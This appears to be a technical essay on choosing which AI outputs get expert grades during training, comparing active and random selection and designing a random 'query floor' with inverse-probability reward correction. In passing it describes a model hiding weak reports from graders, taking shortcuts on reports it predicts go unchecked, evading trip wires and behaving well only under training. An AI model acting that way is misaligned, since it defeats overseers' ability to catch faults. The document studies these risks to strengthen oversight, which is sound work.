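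The random questions would still reach such cases. At a rate of 10%, the agent would encounter ten affected spots, on average, by the time it first asked about one, though a single answer might not outweigh the old answers.

A defender of the distance rule could add the date to the input, so that a case counts as unfamiliar if the nearest earlier question is too old. If the designer treats a year as equivalent to 0.5 mm, the agent can't rely on any answer for more than a year. It would then ask again about familiar cases, but on a timetable the designer sets.

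## Testing chosen queries against random ones

A rule for choosing which cases to label is useful only if it beats picking the same number at random. Random selection is also the easiest rule for an overseer to impose, because it needs no information from the agent. In the Atari experiments, choosing clips by disagreement did no better overall than choosing them at random. In tests on language models, chosen queries have sometimes beaten random ones and sometimes not.

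### Online preference training with four small models

Oh and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing one active rule with random selection on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). They trained the models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The current version of the model wrote the responses throughout training. The tasks were giving harmless replies, giving helpful replies and following general instructions.

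In each round the model writes several responses to every prompt in a batch. Random selection picks pairs of responses by chance. The active rule has two stages:

1. It scores each prompt $x$ by how improbable the model finds its own $M$ responses, $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \log \pi(y^{(m)} \mid x)$, and keeps the prompts with the highest scores.
2. From those prompts it picks the pairs whose *implied rewards* differ most. The implied reward of a response $y$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO and $\beta$ is a constant.

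If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, their implied rewards differ by $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$.

Both stages have weaknesses. The first stage can favour prompts that need long answers, because a long response has a low probability even when the model is fairly sure of every word. The second stage has no basis for ranking when training starts, because the model and its frozen copy are identical and every implied reward is zero.

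Six AI judges supplied the labels in turn: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge then measured the *win rate*, how often it preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Since a model can learn to produce responses that a judge prefers without getting better, Oh and colleagues also tracked its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

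The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, judge and model, mostly with three runs per rule. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 combinations and a lower one in 10. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with chosen ones, so the chosen pairs did not improve the model.

The active rule was also slow. One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. That is a serious drawback when another AI model supplies each label in seconds. It would hardly matter to the report writer's company, because three extra minutes of computing cost far less than an hour of a specialist's time. The win rates are a stronger reason for the company not to use this rule.

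### When training collapsed

Active selection had its clearest benefit with Gemma-2B. On the harmlessness task with Beaver as judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points on average under random selection and held steady under active selection. The table lists every combination in which either selection method led to an average loss of more than nine points.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
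|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| General instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.44 | −0.68 |
| General instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| General instructions | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| General instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | +1.11 | −9.42 |

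Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs when a model is fragile. The first four rows fit this, but the last three do not. Each average also depends on very few runs. In the first row, the standard deviation under random selection was 15.90, which would result if two runs barely changed and the third lost about 28 points. A few runs with large losses could therefore account for all the results in the table.

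The collapses were severe. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model returned empty replies to all 16 sample prompts by step 500, yet its win rate was above 70%. More labels from that judge would not have corrected this, however the company selected them.

### Rare cases and strong starting models

Earlier work was more favourable to chosen queries. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) reported gains from a two-stage rule, and Oh and colleagues based their own rule on it. According to Asghari and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) found that exploration guided by uncertainty can significantly improve a reward model, although they kept the language model fixed. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in this line of work at twofold to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts than they used themselves.

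Das and colleagues (2024) proved that a learner that picks its prompts at random can end up with a policy that stays worse than the best one by a fixed amount. If the learner instead chooses prompts by their active rule, this gap shrinks as it collects more labels.

Random selection is weakest when the informative cases are rare. Suppose the report writer gets 10,000 requests, 20 of them about patents, and patent reports need their own style. With 500 random grades, the specialist sees one patent report on average and has a 36% chance of seeing none. A rule that flagged patent requests as unfamiliar could send several of the reports to the specialist and still leave almost 500 grades for everything else.

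This theory does not conflict with Oh and colleagues' results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that earlier designs, including the one by Das and colleagues, mainly give guarantees for the worst case. An ordinary collection of prompts may be far from the worst case. Oh and colleagues also argue that a modern language model has already learned most of what it needs before preference training begins, so almost any pair of its responses provides the small correction it still needs. They did not test models above 7 billion parameters and leave open whether the result holds at 70 billion or more.

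### How much the candidates differ

Choosing among near-identical responses can't achieve much. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which a model must classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. A judge's choice between the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." gives no information about what the comment means, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" does.

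In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used much more varied candidates. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble of small networks to predict each response's quality, with an estimate of uncertainty. A selection rule picked two responses, and an AI judge labelled the pair. The researchers then used the labelled pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

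| How the rule picks the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that each look best in a random draw | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| The strongest response and its closest rival, on cautious estimates | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| One that looks best and one that looks worst in random draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
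| The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a very small model against a large one, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Three standard active rules for choosing fine-tuning data did worse than random selection, but two rules designed to select pairs with large gaps in quality did far better. Using these two, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones. Most of the gain was on AlpacaEval 2, a test of which responses a judge prefers. Random selection also did much better with two other training algorithms, provided it had plenty of data.

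The last row complicates the case for letting the agent choose. That rule pairs a model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 32 billion and treats the larger model's response as the better one. It uses no labels and no uncertainty estimate, yet it led to the best fine-tuned model. So at least for fine-tuning, much of the benefit came from the contrast between the two responses, which a designer can arrange without measuring the agent's uncertainty. But the same rule produced the worst reward model, because it always compared the same two models.

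*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends choosing near-ties instead, because they are the most ambiguous pairs. The two recommendations serve different aims. An answer the learner can already predict adds little if the aim is to estimate a judge's preferences. But a language model learning what to imitate gets a clearer example when there is a large gap between the two responses, and the judge is less likely to pick the worse one by mistake.

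In their second stage, Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but only among responses from a single small model and only by that model's own measure. The report writer is similarly limited if it writes every candidate itself. Adding reports from earlier versions of the model or from other models would widen the range of candidates for any selection rule.

### How good the estimate is

Asghari and colleagues used the largest model in these comparisons, with 9 billion parameters, and found that choosing queries did help. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. One algorithm had the simulated annotator compare two responses picked at random. The other used 100 small networks to predict the annotator's choice for every possible pair, and submitted the pair on which their predictions varied most. Both algorithms used one label per prompt and updated equally often, but the one that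 chose its pairs reached higher win rates. Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that algorithm's tenfold reduction in labels relative to offline training.

Cruder estimates have helped much less. Wang and colleagues obtained true answers for 20% of a set of mathematics problems and mostly relied on the model's majority answer for the rest. They tested several ways of choosing which problems to label on models of three sizes. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

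| How the rule spends the labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| By the spread of the model's answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| By the probability of its responses | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| By the true effect on training | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| By the trained selector | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

The two simple uncertainty rules scored within about 1.5 points of random selection at every size. The trained selector did much better and beat the rule that was given the true effect of each label, information no real selector would have in advance. Selection alone can't explain that result. The method with the trained selector also dropped doubtful problems and gave less weight to provisional answers, whereas training under the other rules included every uncorrected wrong majority answer. The other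 rules improved when the researchers discarded the unlabelled problems. A company that compares selection rules should therefore check how each one treats the ungraded reports.

An estimate can also go out of date as the model learns. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 30% of a set of mathematics problems. One of their rules picked the problems with the highest perplexity, where the model gave its own answers the lowest average probability per word. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, picking them all before training gave a score of 71.0, compared with 70.8 for random picks. Picking them afresh from each batch during training gave 72.1, compared with 68.2 for random picks.

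The second comparison overstates the active rule's advantage, because random selection did worse when done during training. Compared with the better random score, the gain is 1.3 points instead of 3.9, and only 0.3 for a model with 3 billion parameters. Yi and colleagues' own rule scored higher still, at 72.9, close to the 73.2 from the full set. However, it selects problems on which the model's confidence matches its correctness, which requires having the right answers first. It can shorten training, but it would not reduce the number of reports the specialist has to grade.

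### Choosing the moment to ask for help

Some studies compare chosen and random timing when an agent asks for an action or advice instead of a grade. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot arm learns to pick up a cube. A rule called SPARQ has the arm ask for help when its progress stalls and wait a set period between requests. SPARQ used 13.2% of the query budget and random querying used 12.6%. Both reached a 100% success rate, compared with 61% for an arm that never asked.

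The researchers explain that help is about equally useful at many moments because the task is simple and the arm can always measure its distance from the cube. They still prefer SPARQ because its requests are spread more evenly, which would tire a human helper less. They tested only one simulated task and did not study how results varied across repeated training runs.

They also suggest stopping all queries once the success rate has stayed above a threshold for some time. That is reasonable for the arm, which can detect without a query whether it has picked up the cube, but not for a report writer whose only measure of success is a reward model's score.

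Timing mattered much more in a test of language models on long tasks. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired a cheap model that did the work with a stronger one that gave advice. At each pause, a small controller called ARIA decided whether to consult the adviser, based only on how far the work had progressed, whether any errors had appeared and whether the adviser had already helped. These factors combine into 24 possible situations, and ARIA learned the value of asking in each by trial and error, with a penalty for every consultation. The table shows the results on 50 software repair tasks, averaged over three runs.

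| Who or what decides | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 18.0% |
| The working system itself | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Random timing | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| A fixed schedule | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% |

The fixed schedule provided advice near the start, before delivery, and when work stalled or changed direction. It achieved two-thirds of ARIA's advantage over random timing, and an overseer could impose most of the schedule without consulting the model. On a second set of tasks, the schedule and ARIA both scored 34.7%, compared with 30.7% for random timing. When the working system used its own language model to decide when to ask, it asked rarely and usually late. On the software tasks, 77% of its requests came in the final third of the work.

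These results support letting an algorithm decide when to make the requests, but ARIA never prompted the working model to state its confidence. ARIA learned from 50 training tasks on which the researchers could check success automatically. For the report writer, each such check would require a grade.

### Who decides how many

Most of these tests vary which cases get labeled, while the experimenter fixes the number of labels. When random and active selection each label 20% of problems, both keep producing labels until training ends, so neither can show whether an algorithm free to decide how many labels to request would have stopped after 2%.

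Two of the omissions favour the chosen queries. The judge's standards never change, so old labels don't go out of date. The language model also has no control over which of its responses are labelled, so it cannot learn to keep bad ones away from the judge.

A few studies do let the algorithm decide how many queries to make. Sowietzki and colleagues let ARIA consult the adviser up to four times per task. When they raised the penalty for asking fivefold, ARIA's average fell from 2.78 consultations to 1.55, and its success rate on the software tasks fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. In a setup like this, whoever sets the penalty largely determines how often the algorithm asks.

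*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) presents a controller that requests advice only when a cautious estimate of its value exceeds its price. The controller made over 97% fewer requests than an agent that always asked. Compared with never asking, it improved the average return by about 0.03 on one simulated task and made no difference on another. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a problem closer to grading. Its algorithm picks which language model should answer a prompt, then decides whether to pay for feedback on the response.

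A company could use the report writer to test how well each selection rule decides when to stop requesting grades. It would give every rule the same price per grade, instead of the same number of grades, and let each rule stop at any point. It would then need to judge the final models on grades that the rules had not requested. Otherwise, a rule that stopped too early could look good only because nobody had examined its later reports.

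### Language models that learn to ask

Some training runs do give the language model itself a way to ask. When Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask about gaps in its tasks, a question about a real gap earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end the model also earned the share of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that has probability $p$ of finding a new one is therefore worth

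$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) + 0.25p = 0.65p - 0.1,$$

so asking pays whenever $p$ is above about 15%. This reward encourages the model to ask even when it is only mildly suspicious that something is missing.

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to ask users for missing information. The model loses 0.5 if it asks when it could have answered the question. Sowietzki and colleagues describe SWE-Protégé, in which a small software-engineering model learns to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance.

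In all three systems, the model asks for information or advice that it can use in its current task. No published training run appears to let a language model request a grade on its own finished work. Unlike an answer about a missing fact, which can only help the model's score, a grade can lower it, and a small bonus for asking might not offset the loss.

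## Setting a minimum rate of queries in language-model training

If a language model could request grades, it might learn to keep its weakest reports away from the specialist. A selection rule has no incentive to hide weak reports, but it can still miss them. A query floor guards against both problems because the specialist grades some reports regardless of what the model or the rule estimates. How well the floor works depends on how the company draws those reports and how the training program scores the rest.

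### Any report may go to the specialist

Paul Christiano developed a form of random checking called *counterfactual oversight* in essays hosted on the website Arbital. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. A person reviews the decision only if the coin comes up heads, which has a small probability, say 0.001%, and the review may happen long after the system made the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

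One person can oversee many machines this way. If 1,000 machines each make 1,000 decisions a day, reviewing 0.001% of them means ten reviews a day, and the reviewer can spend an hour on a decision that took a machine one second. Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the rate to zero. A reviewer who never reviews anything gets out of practice, and most systems need some real judgments to learn what they are supposed to predict.

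Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies the idea to ordinary training. After its system has acted, the company randomly selects some of the cases to label and keeps training on them. Any case may be selected, and the system can't predict which ones will be. With a 1% floor, the company waits until the report writer finishes a report, then draws a random number to decide whether the specialist will grade it.

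*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* also requires that the system's output not influence the label. The report writer can't meet this condition, because the specialist has to read a report to grade it. A persuasive report with a hidden error may get a good grade, and random selection doesn't prevent that.

### Why good grades carry over to ungraded reports

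Let $g_t$ be the grade that the specialist would give report $t$. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the company sends the report for grading and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the floor rate. By the time of the draw the report is finished, so $g_t$ can't depend on $Z_t$. On average, the report therefore adds $q\,g_t$ to the total of the grades the company sees. Over the whole run,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Z_t\, g_t\right] = q\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t g_t\right].$$

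If the specialist grades 1,000 reports chosen at random from a run of 100,000 and the grades average 0.6, then 0.6 is also the best estimate of the average for the other 99,000. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.008. This reasoning holds even if later reports differ from earlier ones because the model changes its style, the requests change or the specialist becomes stricter. A front-loaded schedule doesn't support such an estimate, because its grades cover only the early reports.

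The equation fails if the model can predict which reports the specialist will see. It could then work carefully on those and take shortcuts on the rest, and the grades would not reflect the shortcuts. Even so, Christiano expects that methods requiring fewer resources will usually be enough, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographic random numbers to choose their training cases. He wanted to show that a nearly foolproof check exists and requires fairly few resources.

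The same reasoning shows that a low minimum query rate corrects mistakes slowly. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* considers a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. If it needs one correction to drop a bad habit, it makes 100 bad decisions on average, and only the last is corrected. If it needs ten corrections, it makes 1,000 on average. Christiano considers this the main reason to keep the rate fairly high.

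### Why the average does not cover a disaster

If one report out of 100,000 recommends a fatal dose of a drug, a 1% query rate leaves a 99% chance that nobody grades it. A grade of 0 instead of 1 for that report would lower the true average by only 0.00001, far too little to notice. Even if the specialist sees the report, the grade may arrive after a doctor has acted on the report.

Standard guarantees are weak here because the total loss they allow often scales with the gap between the best and worst outcomes, as *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* points out. If the worst report can lose 10,000 points instead of 1, such a guarantee allows 10,000 times as much total loss.

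Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes measuring the probability of a catastrophe separately from the average reward. Before each real episode, an adversary program invents situations and tries to make the agent fail. A judge looks at the results, and any catastrophic failure goes into the training data with a reward of −1. The real episode begins only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This method has limits. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that users may find inputs the adversary missed, that an intelligent system may behave well when it suspects it is in training, and that searching for extremely rare failures can take too much computation.

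A minimum query rate suits work in which a few bad outputs would matter little, such as writing training drafts that nobody will use. If the agent can send emails or change live databases while it trains, the company also needs safeguards that act before any damage occurs.

### What the floor can catch

Suppose the company trains the report writer for 100,000 episodes and can afford 2,000 expert labels. It reserves 1,000 of them as a 1% random floor. Halfway through the run, the model picks up a fault, such as inventing quotations, that affects 1% of its reports. The floor has about 500 labels left. Each one misses the fault with probability 0.99, so all of them miss it with probability

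$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. If the fault affects only 0.1% of reports, the probability is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$, so it more likely than not escapes. If the company had spent all 2,000 labels in the first 20,000 episodes, it would have caught neither fault.

| Floor labels left when the fault appears | Fault in 1% of reports escapes | Fault in 0.1% of reports escapes |
|---|---|---|
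| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The last row shows the result if the company used its entire budget for the floor. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a share $f$ of reports, it needs about $3/f$ random labels after the fault appears. That means 300 labels for the 1% fault. The 0.1% fault needs 3,000, which is more than the whole budget. These figures assume the specialist recognises the fault on seeing it.

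*Handling adversarial errors* contains an extreme example of an error that random checks rarely catch. A system has to answer whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if the three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the process, until a person checks a claim about a single number. If the system's only error is to count 1 as a prime, its answer about the full range is always wrong, but the random path has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1. A company that graded random steps of its reports instead of whole reports could run into the same problem.

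Rare faults call for targeted checks. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano distinguishes errors in situations that almost never receive feedback from single errors with catastrophic consequences. He considers the first kind more fundamental and asks how to pick the cases that would expose those errors soonest. One idea, which *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* builds on, is to ask people the questions on which several predictors disagree. In the company's run, the 0.1% fault affects about 50 reports in the second half, and a selection rule that flagged all of them would use 5% of the labels outside the floor.

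The company could also plant requests that give the model a chance to take a shortcut, and always have the specialist grade the results. Amodei and colleagues call such traps *trip wires*. They warn that a capable agent might detect a trap and avoid it while still misbehaving in less obvious ways.

### Taking away the reward for an ungraded shortcut

Random grading can also change the model's incentives. In the earlier example, the specialist would give the careful report 0.6 and the shortcut 0.2, while the reward model predicts 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the training program records the specialist's grade where there is one and the reward model's prediction elsewhere. The model pays nothing for these grades, because it didn't ask for them. The shortcut's average score is then

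$$0.2q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.7q.$$

The careful report always scores 0.6. The shortcut averages $0.9 - 0.7q$, which falls below 0.6 only when $q > 3/7$, or about 43%. At a 1% query rate, the shortcut averages 0.893. A small minimum query rate therefore barely reduces the incentive to take the shortcut, unless the company also uses the grades to retrain the reward model.

The program can fix this by giving each correction more weight. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's prediction and $g$ the specialist's grade. The program records

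$$s = \hat r + \frac{Z}{q}\,(g - \hat r).$$

Since $Z$ equals 1 with probability $q$, the average of $Z/q$ is 1, and the average score is $\hat r + (g - \hat r) = g$. This is the *inverse-probability correction*. At any query rate above zero, the shortcut scores 0.2 on average and the careful report scores 0.6, which removes the incentive to take the shortcut.

However, the scores become very noisy. At a 1% rate, an ungraded shortcut still scores 0.9, while a graded one scores

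$$0.9 - \frac{0.7}{0.01} = -69.1.$$

The variance of $Z$ is $q(1-q)$, so the variance of $Z/q$ is $(1-q)/q$, and the standard deviation of the score is

$$|g - \hat r|\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = 0.7\sqrt{99} \approx 7.$$

The real difference between the two kinds of report is only 0.4. The specialist would have to grade around 12 shortcuts before that difference was twice the standard error of their average score, and the model would have to write about 1,200 for that many to be graded.

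A designer might limit the damage from such extreme scores by cutting them off at, say, −5. The average score for a shortcut would then be $0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times (-5) = 0.84$, and the agent would again benefit from taking it. In this example, any cutoff above about −29 has that effect. Algorithms that rescale each batch of scores to a standard spread can cause the same problem, because they shrink the few large corrections.

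It's better to reduce the noise by making the reward model more accurate. The standard deviation is proportional to the reward model's error, so the careful report, which the model predicts correctly, has no noise. If the company retrains the reward model on the floor's grades and its prediction for shortcuts falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the standard deviation falls from 7 to 1. Ungraded shortcuts then score 0.3, well below careful work. The correction is still useful for errors that retraining hasn't fixed yet.

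The correction also helps if the model can ask for grades itself. A report it submits for grading scores $g - c$, and one it doesn't submit scores $g$ on average. The grade cancels when the two are compared, as in active reinforcement learning, so the model can no longer expect to gain by hiding weak work.

### Intervals, coin flips and blocks

An overseer can implement a 1% floor by grading every hundredth report, grading each report with an independent probability of 1%, or grading one report drawn at random from each block of 100. All three methods produce about 1,000 grades in 100,000 reports.

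| Type of floor | What the model could predict | Longest run of ungraded reports | Chance of missing a fault in 200 consecutive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hundredth report | Every grade, if it can count | 99 | 0% |
| Independent draws | Nothing | No limit, about 740 on average | 13% |
| One draw per block of 100 | Nothing, if the draw follows the block | 198 | 0% |

The fixed interval has the shortest gaps, but it relies on the model not knowing its place in the sequence. A language model in training usually can't count its earlier reports, because each episode starts afresh, but a request number or date in the prompt could still reveal its position. A fixed interval can also match a repeating order in the requests. If every hundredth request is about finance, the specialist will see only financial reports.

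Independent draws make the timing of grades unpredictable, but the gaps can be long and the total number of grades varies. With an average of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 31, so a company that can't exceed its budget has to aim lower. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) deals with the same risk in a related problem, where a query reveals the best action. Its algorithm also decides when to query by coin flip, and the proof leaves a margin of about $\sqrt{(T \ln T)/2}$ queries below the budget over a run of $T$ steps. For 100,000 steps the margin is 759, so an algorithm with a budget of 1,000 would aim for only about 240. The margin makes the proof easier, but it is much larger than necessary in practice. A company that aims for 910 grades will exceed 1,000 only about once in 700 runs.

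Drawing once per block fixes the number of graded reports and limits the gaps between them. The longest gap occurs when the company draws the first report of one block and the last report of the next. However, the model might learn of the draw partway through a block. If the company draws the tenth report and grades it at once, the next 90 won't be graded. If it hasn't drawn any of the first 99, the last one will certainly be graded. The company avoids both problems by drawing only after the model has finished all 100 reports. Each report still has a 1% chance of selection, so the inverse-probability correction works as before. This is the best choice for most language-model training, which already produces its reports in batches.

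### When the insurance is worth its cost

One objection to a floor is that it wastes expert time, because most random grades confirm what the reward model already predicted. At an hour per grade, a 1% floor would take one specialist about half a year for 100,000 reports and five years for a million.

*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the same concern, arguing that scarce checked examples should go where they are most informative. In its tests on mathematics and programming, they were best used to train a strong teacher model, which then trained a smaller one. Improving the teacher with reinforcement learning first added 7.8 points on a mathematics benchmark. But a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, so these tests leave out one of the main reasons for a minimum query rate.

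Theory gives the objection some support. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studies a program that predicts a sequence and sees a true value only when it queries it. The paper proves that the program's excess error per prediction can shrink to zero even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of predictions. However, this excess is relative to the best constant prediction, which is an undemanding standard.

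A floor that declines like this is also worse at catching late faults. Suppose the company grades every report at first and then grades report $t$ with probability $131/t$, which again comes to about 1,000 grades in 100,000 reports. Only about 91 of those grades fall in the second half, so the chance of missing the 1% fault is 40% instead of 0.7%.

Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, come closer to a mixed scheme. Their program predicts yes-or-no outcomes by combining several forecasters, and gives more weight to those that have done well. In the worst case, they note, the best way to save labels is to flip a coin regardless of past results, and the number of labels has to grow in proportion to the length of the run. To save labels in easier cases, their program asks for the true outcome with probability

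$$q_t = \min\left\{4x(1-x) + \frac{\eta}{3},\ 1\right\},$$

where $x$ is the weighted share of forecasters that predict yes, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. It also divides each observed loss by $q_t$, as in the correction for the shortcut. With ten forecasters and 100,000 predictions, the recommended $\eta$ is about 0.0136. The program then always asks when the forecasters are evenly split, asks about 36% of the time when they split 90 to 10, and asks 0.45% of the time when they all agree.

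This rule has the same worst-case guarantee as a program that sees every outcome. When one forecaster is clearly the best, the number of labels requested grows roughly as the square root of the run length. A learner can therefore avoid many label requests by asking mostly when its forecasters disagree.

The proof doesn't depend on the 0.45%, though, which comes from a convenient approximation. The exact minimum is zero when the forecasters are unanimous. If they all make the same mistake, seeing the outcome can't help the program choose between them, so a guarantee that compares the program with the best forecaster doesn't require a query. The company would still want to know that they were all wrong, so it needs a minimum query rate for a purpose this kind of guarantee doesn't cover.

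Whether the floor is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the company will use the model after training. Suppose drafts do no harm during training, but the finished model will write a million reports for clients. A fault in 1% of them would spoil 10,000 reports, and at 0.6 points each, the loss would be 6,000 points. If each grade subtracts 0.1 points, the 1,000 grades the floor requires subtract 100 points, and they have a 99.3% chance of catching the fault. The floor is therefore worthwhile if the probability of such a fault is above about 1.7%.

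The 0.1% fault would lose 600 points, and the floor catches it only 39% of the time. For that fault alone, the floor is worthwhile only if the probability of the fault is above 42%. Both figures depend on the company being able to repair the fault with little effort once it has seen an example. They also leave out other uses of the floor's grades. This understates the floor's value, because the grades also train the reward model, and chosen queries have not consistently taught language models more than random ones.

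For a model already in use, there is a simple formula for the rate. Suppose a fault begins with probability $h$ at each report, and each faulty report costs $d$. At rate $q$, the model writes $1/q$ faulty reports on average before the specialist grades one, which costs $d/q$ per fault. The total cost per report is

$$cq + \frac{hd}{q},$$

and it is lowest at $q = \sqrt{hd/c}$. With one new fault per 100,000 reports, $d = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$, the best rate is about 0.8%. If faults begin four times as often, the rate should double. The share of reports that a fault affects drops out, because a common fault does damage faster but also gets caught sooner. The formula applies only if the model stays in use long enough for the floor to catch most faults.

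Christiano also argues for grading a model after training ends because training might produce a model that does well only in order to survive training. Such a model might suddenly behave differently once nothing depends on its grades, though he calls this scenario somewhat outlandish. If the model is still graded at random and the grades still affect training, each lapse makes that kind of model less likely to persist.

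A minimum query rate is a poor use of the specialist's time when a program can check the work, when the run is short, or when the company will hardly use the finished model. In these cases, a few early grades may be the best use of that time.

### Running a mixed scheme

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano also prefers to focus human attention on the cases most likely to be informative rather than on a random subset. A company with 2,000 labels for 100,000 reports could combine the two kinds of query as follows.

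1. **Set the floor.** Decide how common a fault must be before the floor has to catch it, and how quickly. A fault in a share $f$ of reports has a 95% chance of discovery within $n$ reports if $q = 3/(fn)$. To catch a 1% fault within 30,000 reports, the rate must be 1%, which reserves 1,000 labels. Draw them from finished batches, and give neither the model nor the selection rule access to the draw.

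2. **Let the agent or a selection rule spend the rest.** The other 1,000 labels can go to reports on which several reward models disagree, to unfamiliar requests or to reports that the model submits itself. If the rule finds nothing worth grading, its labels can wait, but the floor continues.

3. **Log the probability that each report had of being graded.** This is 1 for a report that the rule or the model chose outright, and $q$ for any other. If the rule itself chooses at random, with probability $p$, the total is $q + (1-q)p$. The inverse-probability correction uses the logged number in place of $q$. For example, if the rule gives a shortcut a 10% chance, the total is 10.9% and the standard deviation of its score falls from 7 to 2.

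4. **Compare the grades with the reward model's predictions.** Do this separately for floor queries and chosen queries, before the reward model trains on the new grades. The raw averages can mislead, because a good rule looks for difficult reports, which naturally score lower. A good rule should also find larger prediction errors than the floor does. If the chosen reports match their predictions while the floor reports score 0.15 below theirs, the rule is missing something that the reward model overrates. With 100 grades of each kind and a typical spread of 0.25 in the errors, a difference of more than about 0.11 is unlikely to be chance. A rare fault won't move these averages, so the specialist should also report any serious fault individually.

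5. **Raise the rate when the two diverge.** Have the specialist regrade some old reports as well, to see whether the model has changed or the standards have. If the warning comes after 60,000 reports, the floor and the rule have each used 600 labels, and 800 are left. Doubling the floor to 2% for the last 40,000 reports uses all 800, so the company must either stop the chosen queries or buy more grades. The overseer can lower the rate again once the cause is clear, but good scores should never take it below the original 1%, because the model could then earn its way out of being checked.
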